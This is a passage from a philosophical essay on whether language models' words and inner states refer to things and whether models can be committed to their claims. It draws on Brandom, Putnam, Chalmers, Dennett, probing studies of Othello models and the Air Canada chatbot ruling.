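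Human intentions might still explain the name's reference in some other way, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities. The intentions might come from the people who rate a model's answers during later training, but Lederman and Mahowald suspect that models without this training could do nearly as well. They might come from the designers, but then the problem of the two teams returns. Perhaps the user who asked for the name intended it to refer to whomever the facts fitted. But a program that generates prompts at random could have produced the same request by chance, and they think that "Marion Starlight" would still have referred to Robespierre. The reader is the most promising candidate, but a reader can make equally good sense of a meaningless sentence that the wind has blown into the sand.

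They conclude that the simplest explanation is that the model *intends* "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, so for them the new name is evidence that models have both. According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp is more cautious and suggests that a new name might depend only on "basic reference", a capacity to have a particular thing in mind that doesn't require language or full-blown beliefs. A model might achieve this by processing the text it receives and produces.

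Lederman and Mahowald require a model to have a whole set of beliefs, desires and intentions, though these can consist in a pattern of behaviour. Pepp's requirement is weaker in that it involves no beliefs, but stronger in that the model must have the object in mind before it has the name. This is a version of the old idea that thought comes first and words label its objects, and it is surprising to apply it to a system trained only on text. It isn't very plausible for Robespierre. A model could hardly have him in mind except through "Robespierre" and other words about him, so "Marion Starlight" may just borrow its reference from the old name, as a code name does. Pepp's suggestion is much more plausible for the drawing, which is one of the few things a text-only system is not cut off from. The characters that make up the drawing are part of the model's own input.

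A description may explain how the name "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre without requiring intentions or basic reference. Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by description, and Koch notes that a model could in principle do this too. The words in the description would have inherited their references in the usual way. But a description has to fit only one person, and much of what GPT-4 wrote also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre and not to Saint-Just, something besides the description must make it so. Researchers could look for it by rerunning the end of the game many times and asking who Marion Starlight was. If the answers varied between the two men, it would be wrong to say that the model had meant one of them all along. If the answer was always Robespierre, even when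 the facts the model had given fitted both men equally well, the explanation by intention would look much stronger.

### From words to thoughts

The externalists have the stronger argument about names and ordinary nouns. When a model writes that strawberries are red, the word "strawberries" very probably refers to strawberries, but it doesn't follow that the model is thinking about them. Words on a photocopy can refer to Shakespeare, and the man in Searle's room could hand out a note in Chinese saying that Tomas was late without having any thought about Tomas. Mandelkern and Linzen say that a system's words might refer even if the system itself does not, and Koch likewise limits his argument to the words.

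Once Luke has the name "Peano", he can wonder whether Peano was Italian, look him up, and take back his claim when his teacher corrects him. The name gives these thoughts their object, and he could not have had them without it. But he could already wonder about things and change his mind before he saw the name. So language can give a thinker something to think about, including things he would never otherwise have come across, but producing a word that refers to something doesn't make a system a thinker.

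Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models' words have no meaning because models lack the relevant beliefs and intentions. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show that models have no thoughts, because it takes the lack of those beliefs and intentions as a premise. Anyone who doubts that premise needs separate evidence about what goes on inside the models.

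## Whether structure learned from text gives inner states content

A model can write that Tomas is late without having any thought about him. To find out whether it has one, we have to look at its inner states, the vectors it computes between reading a question and writing an answer. These vectors form orderly patterns. For example, the vector for "red" tends to lie closer to the one for "orange" than to the one for "green". Some researchers think relations like these are enough to give the vectors content. Critics reply that a pattern could match the colours without being about them, because it would match many other things too.

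### Meaning as a place in a network

According to conceptual role semantics, which the philosopher Ned Block defended in 1986, a concept gets its meaning from its role in a person's thinking. The role includes what leads her to apply the concept, what she concludes from it and what it leads her to do. Brandom's theory is similar, but the roles in it depend on speakers' obligations to one another, while Block's are causal patterns that one mind could have by itself. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models have probably learned much of these roles.

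One of their examples is the postage stamp. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass or larger than a house, and we would still recognise them as stamps. They conclude that we understand the word through its connections with "letter", "payment" and "delivery". When people began to pay by credit card, everyone knew immediately that a card could buy a stamp. Similarly, most people who learn that force equals mass times acceleration can say little about what force or mass ultimately is, but the equation means something to them.

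Piantadosi and Hill think that models can learn from text how people's concepts are related, because people who had those concepts wrote the text. Similarly, someone could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, because gravity produces them. Physicists have also shown that a record of one changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct a process that involves several. So it would be rash to assume that text contains too little information to reveal these relations.

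Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as only one optional aspect of meaning. People understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine can exist. Bender and Koller's octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but Piantadosi and Hill compare it to people who don't know that water is H₂O and still mean something by "water". The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who know no chemistry can still drink water and point to it. And we understand "perpetual motion machine" because we know about machines and motion, which do exist. A word can have meaning without a referent, but it doesn't follow that a whole vocabulary could.

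In *Language Machines* (2025), Leif Weatherby goes further and revives Saussure's idea that a language consists of differences. *Computation and its Connotations*, a review of the book, explains why Word2vec seems to support him. Only the position of each word's vector relative to the others matters. If engineers train two networks on the same texts from different random starting points, the relative positions tend to come out the same. They even allow a kind of arithmetic:

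king − man + woman ≈ queen.

Weatherby sets aside what words refer to and what speakers intend. He thinks that for a language model, as for a poet, producing text whose parts fit together comes before getting the facts right. *Language Models as Semiotic Machines* (2024) also recommends a theory of meaning without reference, because pretraining gives a model only text. The reviewer, a follower of Sellars and Brandom, replies that Weatherby neglects inference. A blind biologist may be unable to recognise a tiger by sight, but she must know that if something is a tiger, it is an animal. This is a relation between sentences, and we can't determine which inferences are good from the distance between two words.

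Millière and Buckner report that Block himself wondered whether a concept's role is its content or only helps to determine it. The roles he described also connected perception with action, and a text-only model has neither in any ordinary sense. Another difficulty is that if every connection counts, changing one belief changes the meaning of every word. A better account of the network might be enough to answer these objections. But there is also an argument that no network of relations, however good, could determine what its parts are about.

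### Shuffling what the words refer to

In 1927 Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. The British mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that in any collection with enough things in it, some relation among them will have whatever structure we like. So if we knew only that some relation gave the world a certain structure, we would know little more than how many things it contained. Putnam later used a similar idea to argue about reference.

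Suppose a language has names for three people, and two predicates, "lives in Lisbon" and "is waiting for". Only Tomas lives in Lisbon. Nadia is waiting for Tomas, and nobody else is waiting for anyone. Now reinterpret the language by putting Nadia in place of Tomas, Inès in place of Nadia, and Tomas in place of Inès:

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tomas" | Tomas | Nadia |
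| "Nadia" | Nadia | Inès |
| "Inès" | Inès | Tomas |
| "lives in Lisbon" | true of Tomas only | true of Nadia only |
| "is waiting for" | true of Nadia with respect to Tomas | true of Inès with respect to Nadia |

"Tomas lives in Lisbon" is still true, because "Tomas" now refers to Nadia and "lives in Lisbon" is now true of her. "Nadia is waiting for Tomas" is still true, because "Nadia" now refers to Inès, "Tomas" refers to Nadia, and "is waiting for" is now true of Inès with respect to Nadia. "Inès lives in Lisbon" and "Tomas is waiting for Nadia" are still false, the second because "is waiting for" is not true of Nadia with respect to Inès.

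We can prove this for every sentence. Let π be the shuffle, a the person a name usually refers to, and F the set of people a predicate is usually true of. Because π never sends two people to the same person,

a is in F if and only if π(a) is in π(F).

The same reasoning applies to pairs of people, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences with "not" or "and" keep theirs because they depend only on the truth of their parts. "Someone lives in Lisbon" keeps its truth value because the shuffle leaves the same three people in the group. The logical relations between sentences also stay the same, so they don't determine whether "Tomas" refers to Tomas or to Nadia.

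Changing the facts, for example by moving Tomas to Paris, would not reveal a shuffle that reinterprets the words for every possible situation. Putnam described such a shuffle in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He showed that "A cat is on a mat" could keep its truth value in every situation even if, as things actually are, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees.

The argument applies to people as well as machines. If only the relations among Nadia's beliefs mattered, nothing would determine whom she was thinking about. But she is thinking about Tomas, so something else must determine it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make a related argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem*: indefinitely many networks of representations would be coherent, so at least part of a network needs a more direct connection with the world. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that reference is optional, but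 if their theory can't distinguish a thought about Tomas from a thought about Nadia, it leaves out much of what we wanted to know about content.

### Asymmetry and anchors

A better reply is that people's concepts form a rich and irregular network, which might fit the world in only one way. Similarly, a map of an island with an irregular coastline fits the island in only one orientation, while a map of a perfectly round island fits in any. Relations among colours are also irregular. The most vivid yellow, for instance, is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so swapping the two would change their relations to black and white.

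The language with three names is also irregular. If the predicates keep their usual meanings, only one assignment of names to people keeps the same sentences true. "Tomas" must refer to the person who lives in Lisbon, "Nadia" to the person who is waiting for him, and "Inès" to the third. The shuffle worked because it changed the predicates along with the names. Likewise, the map fits the island in only one position if distances on paper stand for distances on the ground, but it would fit any island if they could stand for any relation. So an irregular structure narrows the possible interpretations only once something has settled what some of the relations are.

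An anchor is a connection that settles what some part of the network stands for. If something connects the name "Tomas" to Tomas, we can still swap who "Nadia" and "Inès" stand for. If something connects "is waiting for" to the relation of waiting, we can't reassign any of the names, because that would change who was waiting for whom. That one anchor is enough for this tiny language, and a few might settle much of a larger one.

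Putnam thought that anchors would not help. He argued that saying a causal connection ties "Tomas" to Tomas only adds another sentence to our theory, and we can reinterpret "causal connection" too. The American philosopher David Lewis answered that the causal connection itself is supposed to fix the reference, not our statement that it exists. Lewis also thought that some interpretations are better because they assign words to natural groups, such as cats, rather than arbitrary collections. His answer about causation seems right, since Tomas could cause Nadia to think of him even if nobody had a theory of reference. For a language model, then, we need to know both how much structure it has learned and whether anything anchors that structure.

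### Colours and directions recovered from text

Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared language models' representations of colour words with CIELAB, a colour space designed so that the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. The arrangement of the words in the models partly matched the arrangement of the colours in CIELAB, although the models had learned only from text.

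Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested whether a few examples could connect such an arrangement to something outside ordinary language. They gave models some colour words with their RGB codes, which tell a screen how much red, green and blue light to produce (red is [255; 0; 0]), then asked for the codes of other colour words. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, did well. In a similar test, they drew small grids out of text characters and used the position of one character to illustrate words such as "left" or "north". GPT-3 could apply related words that the examples had left out, but smaller models could not.

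GPT-3 might have memorised colour codes or diagrams from its training texts. To check this, the researchers also rotated the grid worlds, so that each direction word stood for a new direction but the relations between the words stayed the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that GPT-3 could generalise even in the rotated worlds. Its training texts were unlikely to have used "north" in these ways, so the model was probably relying on what it had learned about how directions are related.

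This result fits the permutation argument. What GPT-3 had learned from text was compatible with several worlds, and a few examples settled which one the experimenters meant. But the examples were only numbers and characters, which connected the word "red" with a code that people use for a colour. The experiment therefore shows that a good structure needs little anchoring, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 already had thoughts about red.

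More recent work supports the claim that such structures are rich enough that they can be matched in only a few ways. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) studied embedding models, which turn a passage of text into one vector. They trained a translator between two models' vectors without data showing which vectors came from the same passage. In the best cases, the translated vectors had a similarity of 0.92 to the correct ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their counterparts without error.

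The result would be very surprising if each model had arranged meanings in its own way. But all these models learned from human writing, so they may agree because people write about things in similar ways. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that unicorns and Sherlock Holmes also have places in the shared structure. It therefore rejects Minyoung Huh and colleagues' proposal that different networks come to share a structure because they all capture the same underlying reality.

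### A board inside a model of Othello

The board game Othello allows a stricter test, because researchers can work out the exact position after every move. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and turning over their opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, with no description of the rules or the board. After training, the next move it rated most likely was illegal about once in 10,000 times.

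To find out how it did this, they trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of each square from the transformer's vectors. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe trained on a network that had not learned any Othello. They then changed the vectors so that the probe would read a particular disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions changed to match, even when the altered position could never occur in a real game. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) later found that a simpler probe works if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

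At the time, many readers took this to mean that the transformer had a small model of the board and used it to work out its moves. But according to Millière and Buckner, researchers found in 2024 that the transformer combines the results of many separate rules, some of which conflict. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) used a small number of examples to further train Othello models to reconstruct boards. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed the right next moves. In the same paper, a transformer that accurately predicted the orbits of planets did not recover the law of gravity when trained to predict forces.

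On the other hand, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello work with seven kinds of language model and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy. So the original finding holds, in that information about the board is present and affects the moves. But the model mainly tracks what its task requires. This raises the frog problem again, because the same inner state might be about the discs on the board or only about which moves are legal.

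Othello is also a much easier case than ordinary language, because the list of moves completely determines the board. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose model made by Anthropic, while it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found patterns associated with Texas between those for "Dallas" and "Austin". When they replaced the Texas patterns with patterns for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found patterns for ideas such as smallness that the model used in English, French and Chinese, which is some evidence that its inner states do not depend entirely on particular words. But they reported that their methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

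### Carrying information and being used

Millière and Buckner explain that many philosophers set two conditions for an inner state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, and the system must use that information. They illustrate these conditions with a model's choice between "is" and "are". After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should write "are" because "keys" is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

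To test the first condition, researchers train a probe to tell from the model's vectors whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, then try the probe on new sentences. If the probe does well, the vectors contain the information, but it may not affect what the model writes. To test for use, researchers remove the information and leave the rest of the vector as it was, a procedure called ablation. When Karim Lasri and colleagues (2022) removed information about number in this way, the model became worse at choosing verbs.

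Researchers can also study a model's mistakes. Suppose a model writes "are" after "The key to the cabinets", and a probe of its inner state classifies the subject as plural. Researchers can then shift that state towards the pattern for singular subjects. If the model now writes "is", the original state probably caused the mistake.

Probes can mislead. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2024) tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They had probably learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as sounding like a simple sentence from Wikipedia.

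Even a reliable probe would not settle whether a state is correct. In the example about the cabinets, the researchers call the state wrong because they assume it is about the subject of the sentence. If it is about whichever noun has the most influence, it is correct, because that noun is plural. The tests show what the state depends on and what it affects, but not what it is supposed to match. A thermostat can also pass both tests, because the bend in its metal strip carries information about the temperature and controls the furnace. To call a bend mistaken, we would also need an account of what the strip is for.

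### What the training selected

The vector grounding problem, as Coelho Mollo and Millière call it, is the question of how a model's vectors could be about anything independently of how people interpret them. They argue that much of what people call grounding does not solve it, because connecting a word with a sensory image, a definition or a database entry only connects one representation with another. A solution requires referential grounding, a connection with the things themselves. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees about this but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

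Coelho Mollo and Millière use an imaginary implant, the sensorigraph, to argue that having sensory data is not the same as referring to things. The implant records everything that millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. Engineers train a network on these recordings to predict what comes next, in clips of about five seconds. Its representation of "football" would have rich connections with kicks, shouts and muddy pitches. But like a text-only model, it would have learned entirely from records of other people's contact with the world. So if a text-only model's lack of direct contact means that its states are about nothing, the same is true of this network's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does.

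On their view, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. The information can reach a model through writers who have seen the things they describe. The source of the function is less clear. Millière and Buckner cite the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who doubts that next-token prediction could provide it. If every text had wrongly put Lisbon two hours behind Paris, pretraining would have favoured a state that led the model to repeat the error. This suggests that pretraining selects states because they help the model match the texts, whether or not the texts are true.

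Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that the later stages of training change what the states are for. People who compare a model's answers prefer accurate ones, so training on their preferences can favour states that help the model get facts right. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they also allow that some models achieve referential grounding in limited domains without this kind of training. They don't claim that a model whose states refer to things also understands language.

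States that first arose for predicting text could later acquire a new function, so their origin is no objection. Feathers probably evolved before flight, perhaps to keep animals warm, and natural selection later adapted them for flying. The more serious difficulty is that people can reward only what they believe to be accurate. If most people thought that Lisbon was two hours behind Paris, they would favour the wrong answer. Their preferences could select a state for matching their opinions instead of the facts, much as natural selection could favour the frog's response for detecting flies or for detecting small dark things.

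The answer is more convincing when something other than opinion checks the result. When developers reward a model for writing a program that passes a test, the reward doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the program, although the test may be badly designed. To extend the answer to the Lisbon example, researchers would need evidence that training kept a particular state because it tracked the time in Lisbon, and would have weakened the state otherwise. They could train some copies of a model with raters who shared a false belief and others with raters who checked the facts, then compare the resulting states. Coelho Mollo and Millière have described how a model's states could come to be about the world, but without such evidence they have not shown that any particular state is.

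### Thinking without any senses

Some critics of language models argue more simply that thinking requires senses and a text-only model has none. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, disputes the first premise. He starts with a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully grown and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed. This man has senses he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses, or even mental images. It might think that one plus one is two, then prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

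Chalmers argues that because we can conceive of a being that thinks without any senses, such a being is possible unless we find a reason why it isn't. He looks for one in several theories about the mind. Some psychologists hold that every concept depends on sensory experience. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and studies of mathematical thinking mostly count against it. Externalists' examples, such as "water", do not show that every concept depends on a thinker's surroundings. Theories that tie thought to the body or to action may likewise be right about some thoughts, but he finds no good reason to extend them to all.

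Davidson and Sellars would give a different reason, which is that a being that had never spoken with anyone could not have thoughts, so we can't simply imagine one doing arithmetic. The evidence from animals and infants makes it hard to claim that all thought needs language, but it doesn't show that a creature could prove theorems without ever having learned from others. Chalmers makes a good case that lacking senses doesn't by itself rule out thought. His argument gives less support to the claim that a pure thinker is possible, and he doesn't use it to show that language models think.

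He also accepts that a pure thinker would have serious limits. It could not fully understand "red" or "loud", or know how to ride a bicycle. It could not pick out a cup by sight and think of it as *that* cup, and it probably could not think of Barack Obama except through a description. Its thoughts about the outside world would mostly concern structure, such as that certain quantities exist and obey certain laws.

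Newman's objection threatens these thoughts. If the thinker supposes only that some relation has a certain structure, it will almost certainly be right, but it will have supposed very little. Chalmers avoids this by letting the thinker have concepts such as cause and law, so that it can suppose that the quantities are related by laws. He thinks these concepts get their content largely from their role in thinking, and that this content, unlike the kind Piantadosi and Hill describe, determines when a thought is true. The example of the shuffled language suggests that his view is more plausible for logic and arithmetic than for causes. "There are exactly three people" means the same however we shuffle the people, but "causes", like "is waiting for", expresses a relation between things, so we would need to know what determines which relation it expresses.

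A being that could also exchange written messages would have fewer limits. It could read about Obama and come to think about him through other people's use of his name. It could talk sensibly about red, as blind people do, though Chalmers thinks its understanding would remain incomplete. If language models can think at all, he expects them to have similar limits.

### What images and action add

An image-and-text model can learn by comparing pictures with captions, so that a photograph of a strawberry gets a vector close to the one for the words "a strawberry". Chalmers notes that learning from images has improved models' thinking surprisingly little. On standardised exams, for example, the version of GPT-4 trained on images as well as text usually scored about the same as the version trained only on text. He argues that a powerful text-only model should do about as well on written questions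 if it gets the same information in words.

It is also unclear whether a model that takes images as input sees them, because someone could write out the numbers that encode a picture and give them to a text-only model. Chalmers considers three possibilities: neither model can have anything like sensory experience or sensory concepts, both can, or only the model with image input can, because images play a different role in it. He leans towards the view that both can, but leaves the question open.

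Whether a network's states refer to things depends more on where its input numbers come from than on their form. Photographs of strawberries would look the same even if English speakers started calling the fruit "cherries". Image input can therefore provide anchors that do not depend on what people call things, and a network with a rich enough structure may need only a few of them. But Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that image input is enough for reference. A model that learns to match captions with pictures may have states whose only function is to do that matching.

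Action can provide a more demanding check. Suppose a robot is learning to pick up cups, and training keeps the changes that help it succeed. If an inner state places the cup too far left, the gripper misses. The miss doesn't depend on what anyone thinks or has written about the cup, so training gives the state the function of tracking where the cup is. A body alone would not give a state this function, since a machine that only repeated the same movement would learn nothing from its misses.

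Text may still supply much of the structure. Chalmers reports that researchers can adapt a text-only model's representations to control a body with only brief further training. A robot that learned this way could be wrong about where a cup was, even if everyone who trained it made the same mistake.

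## Whether a system can be committed to what it says

Nadia had to take back her claim that Tomas was late once Inès had found his message. A robot that reaches for a cup and misses has also made a mistake, but it has not taken back a claim. Brandom thinks that sentences get their content from exchanges like Nadia's. On his view, a system means something by "Tomas is late" only if it can undertake a commitment, keep it while entitled to it, and withdraw it when not. Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that debates about reference leave this question open, because a model can refer to the right things and still make false or unstable claims about them.

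### Abilities that add up to talking

Brandom (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, accepts Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a person. If a machine would pass no matter how long and varied the conversation, he sees no point in denying that it talks. But he doubts one common reason for expecting machines to pass, the view that thinking just is manipulating symbols by rules. Computers also manipulate symbols to model forest fires, and the model is not a fire, so anyone who says that a model of thinking is itself thinking needs a special argument.

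Brandom would rather ask which abilities make up the ability to talk. Someone who can multiply and subtract can do long division by following a procedure, and people can learn to multiply before they can divide. Wiggling a finger is different, because nobody does it by doing something simpler. Brandom takes artificial intelligence to be the claim that talking is like long division. For that to be true, an algorithm would have to combine simpler abilities into the ability to talk, and it would have to be possible to have each of them without being able to talk. Without the second requirement the claim would be trivial, since talking could count as one of the simpler abilities.

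He doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument against this. His best candidate for an ability that can't be broken down is updating, which means adjusting other beliefs when one belief changes. Nobody can talk without it, because understanding a claim involves knowing what difference it makes to everything else one is committed to. That difference depends on the speaker's other beliefs. Nadia could tell from Tomas's message, "six my time", that he was not late. If she had also believed that he was spending the day in Paris, the same message would have confirmed that he was late.

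Language makes updating much harder, as Brandom shows with an example from Fodor. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is on. When the fridge starts up, every particle in the floor under Nadia's feet becomes a fridgeon, but she should still trust the floor to hold her. Speakers can invent endless properties like this one, and any new fact changes some of them for every object in the world. Nadia can't check them all, and she can't keep a permanent list of properties to ignore, because each of them matters to some inference. An electrician looking for a fault in Fodor's kitchen, for example, might care about fridgeons. So for each inference, a speaker has to ignore whatever is irrelevant to it. Brandom adds that a creature can ignore only what it can attend to, and no dog can attend to fridgeons. He sees no reason to think an algorithm could build this ability out of things dogs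 can do.

Brandom's argument shows that creatures without language lack the ability to sort relevant from irrelevant properties, but it doesn't show that this ability couldn't be built from simpler ones. Similarly, a person who can only multiply and subtract can't divide until someone shows her how to combine the two. Brandom says that we have no idea how to build the sorting ability that way, which was a fair comment in 2007.

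The argument might seem to imply that children, who start without language, could never learn to talk. Brandom replies that training can produce an ability even if no algorithm breaks it down into simpler ones. A trainer presents something, the pupil responds, the trainer reacts, and the pupil responds differently in future. We can learn only from experience whether this will work on a particular kind of creature.

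Language models complicate Brandom's distinction. Developers train them, and nobody could have written the rules in advance, but the result of the training is an algorithm. To produce each token, a computer does a vast number of simple operations, such as multiplications and additions, each of which a pocket calculator could do. So if a trained model can talk, talking breaks down into abilities that non-talkers have, even though nobody understands the breakdown well enough to have designed it. If Brandom's doubt was justified, there should be some part of updating that the models can't do, and experiments could look for it.

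### Statistical patterns and norms

A model that writes "The capital of France is Paris" has produced a true sentence, but Leighton asks in *Do LLMs Speak?* whether it has said anything. Philosophers who start from Brandom disagree. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think his theory suits language models well. If meaning came from speakers' intentions, we would first have to find out whether models have intentions. Brandom explains the content of thoughts by the norms for using sentences, so Arai and Tsugawa can discuss what a model's sentences mean while staying neutral about its mind.

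They find a place for norms in the training that uses people's rankings of answers. Developers train a second network to give each answer a score, r, so that

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier output. Arai and Tsugawa base a consensus theory of truth for models partly on this process. This departs from Brandom, who thinks that a whole community can be wrong. A ranking also shows only which answer people preferred, whereas a challenge shows which claim needed a reason. A model might score well simply because its answers sound confident.

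*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) proposes a way to detect this. Annotators rate how forcefully a text makes its claims and, separately, how well it supports them, and the gap between the two ratings is the text's score. In Brandom's terms, a large gap means the speaker claims more than it is entitled to. Readers who trust such a text will use its exaggerated claims as premises, so their conclusions will also be poorly supported.

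Like Arai and Tsugawa, Sambrotta (2026) draws on Brandom in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He defends and extends an article which holds that models conform to patterns of inference without being bound by norms. On this view, adults who correct a child treat her as answerable for what she said, whereas training only teaches a model which words tend to go together, and further rounds of feedback don't change that. So a chatbot that gives reasons or takes back a claim on request is simulating assertion, and Sambrotta calls the results "degenerate speech acts". He also denies that chatbots are partway to asserting things, as small children are, because he thinks chatbots respond to norms of a different kind.

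The pupil who added two showed that fitting a rule differs from being bound by it, but a model's statistical training doesn't settle whether the model is bound by rules or only fits them. A complete account of Nadia's brain would also describe only regularities, and Brandom doesn't look for norms there. She is bound by what she says because of how she and other people treat it. Sambrotta himself made a similar point in *If God Looked Into AIs* (2023), where he argued that following a rule doesn't depend on inner states or mechanisms. If so, it is hard to see why a statistical mechanism should disqualify a system. Marchettoni is more consistent on this point in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (2025). He argues that any system belongs in the space of reasons if it can play Brandom's game, in which speakers ask one another for reasons and give them, and that the complexity of neural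 networks is no obstacle to this.

### Being held to a claim

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that chatbots are not committed to what they say. Only people decide whether a chatbot's answer is correct and are accountable for it, and the answer has no normative standing until people take it up. More capable models would not change this, he says, because commitment requires the speaker to belong to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction her and she bears the consequences. No test of a system's behaviour could show that it has such a position, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it one.

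If commitment is a status that other people can confer, perhaps they could commit a system to its claims just by treating it as committed. Brandom's *Making It Explicit* offers some support for this. In eighteenth-century Britain, a man who accepted a shilling from a recruiting officer had enlisted, whether or not he knew what taking the coin meant. He became a soldier because the army and the courts treated him as one.

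In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt. The chatbot had said he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's rules did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The decision fits Fenoglio's description, since the consequences fell on the airline. Sambrotta rejects the idea that chatbots assert things on someone else's behalf, on the grounds that there is typically no identifiable party who bears responsibility. The case is awkward for his view because the tribunal readily identified one.

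If the tribunal had accepted the airline's argument, it is not clear what it could have done to the chatbot. In his 2023 paper, Sambrotta says that we can hold a system responsible only if we can assess it, correct it and sanction it, and he doubts that today's machines can appreciate a punishment, because they can't suffer. But a speaker can be corrected without suffering, as Nadia was when she withdrew her claim because Inès showed her a message. In Brandom's game, the usual penalty for an unsupported claim is that others stop relying on it. Others could penalize a system this way if it kept a record of its claims and people remembered which system had made them. Some chatbots start each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so they can withdraw a claim on Monday and repeat it on Tuesday. Companies design them this way and can change it.

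Even so, being treated as answerable is not enough, since people could hold a parrot to its word and take away its seeds when it was wrong about the colour of a tie. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom says that if a creature has commitments only because an interpreter attributes them, its intentionality is derived from the interpreter's, and that original intentionality belongs to communities whose members interpret one another. The recruit could protest that the officer had tricked him, because he too could judge who owed what to whom. A system would likewise have to hold others to their claims. Chatbots already object to what users tell them, and one could have pointed out to Nadia that Lisbon is an hour behind. Fenoglio would say that the objection has no standing until Nadia accepts it, but this doesn't distinguish the chatbot from Inès, whose objection would also have achieved nothing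 if Nadia had ignored it.

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) studied models that interact only with one another. They formed groups of 24 to 200 copies of a model and repeatedly paired them at random. Each copy chose a name from a list, gaining points if its partner had chosen the same one and losing points otherwise. The groups settled on a shared name although no copy could see what the whole group was doing. Fenoglio argues that such conventions are not norms until people assess them. A simpler reason to doubt that they are norms is that a copy that changes its choice after losing points is adapting to the others, and the game gave it no way to object that another copy had used the *wrong* name. Researchers could add that option to test whether the copies would correct one another even when doing so lost them points.

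### Beliefs as the best prediction

Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by attributing them to it, a standard that doesn't mention norms. He calls this method the intentional stance. We assume that the system is rational, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever would serve its desires if its beliefs were true.

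In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict everything on Earth using physics. The Martian and a human hear a woman on the phone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian gets the same result after calculating the paths of countless particles, and can't understand how the human managed it. Dennett thinks the Martian has missed a real pattern. The intentional stance doesn't make everything a believer. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing it believes it is at the centre of the universe, but we could already predict that without giving it beliefs.

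The American philosopher Ned Block objected by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. We could predict its replies by attributing beliefs to it, but it only looks them up. Dennett can answer that no such machine could exist, because there are far too many possible conversations to store. The same fact counts against the idea that a language model merely retrieves stored replies. Block's example still suggests that how a system produces its behaviour matters, not just how well we can predict it.

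Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models' dispositions to act are stable enough for beliefs and desires to explain what the models do. They find some encouraging evidence, especially from games in which a model has to respond to other players' choices, but judge it inconclusive. One problem is that a model's apparent desires depend on its instructions. The same model avoids risks when told to play a cautious banker and takes them when told to play a gambler. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. Larger models' choices fitted a single ranking better, and the largest models almost never preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the preferences models express in surveys can change a good deal with the format of the question.

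The British philosopher Keith Frankish offers a way to attribute a small number of stable states to chatbots. In *What Are Large Language Models Doing?* (2024), he treats them as players of a "chat game". We can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger, without crediting it with opinions about anything besides chess. Similarly, on his account, a chatbot aims to make suitable replies, and its beliefs are about which replies are suitable. When it writes that Tomas is late, it need not have any belief about Tomas.

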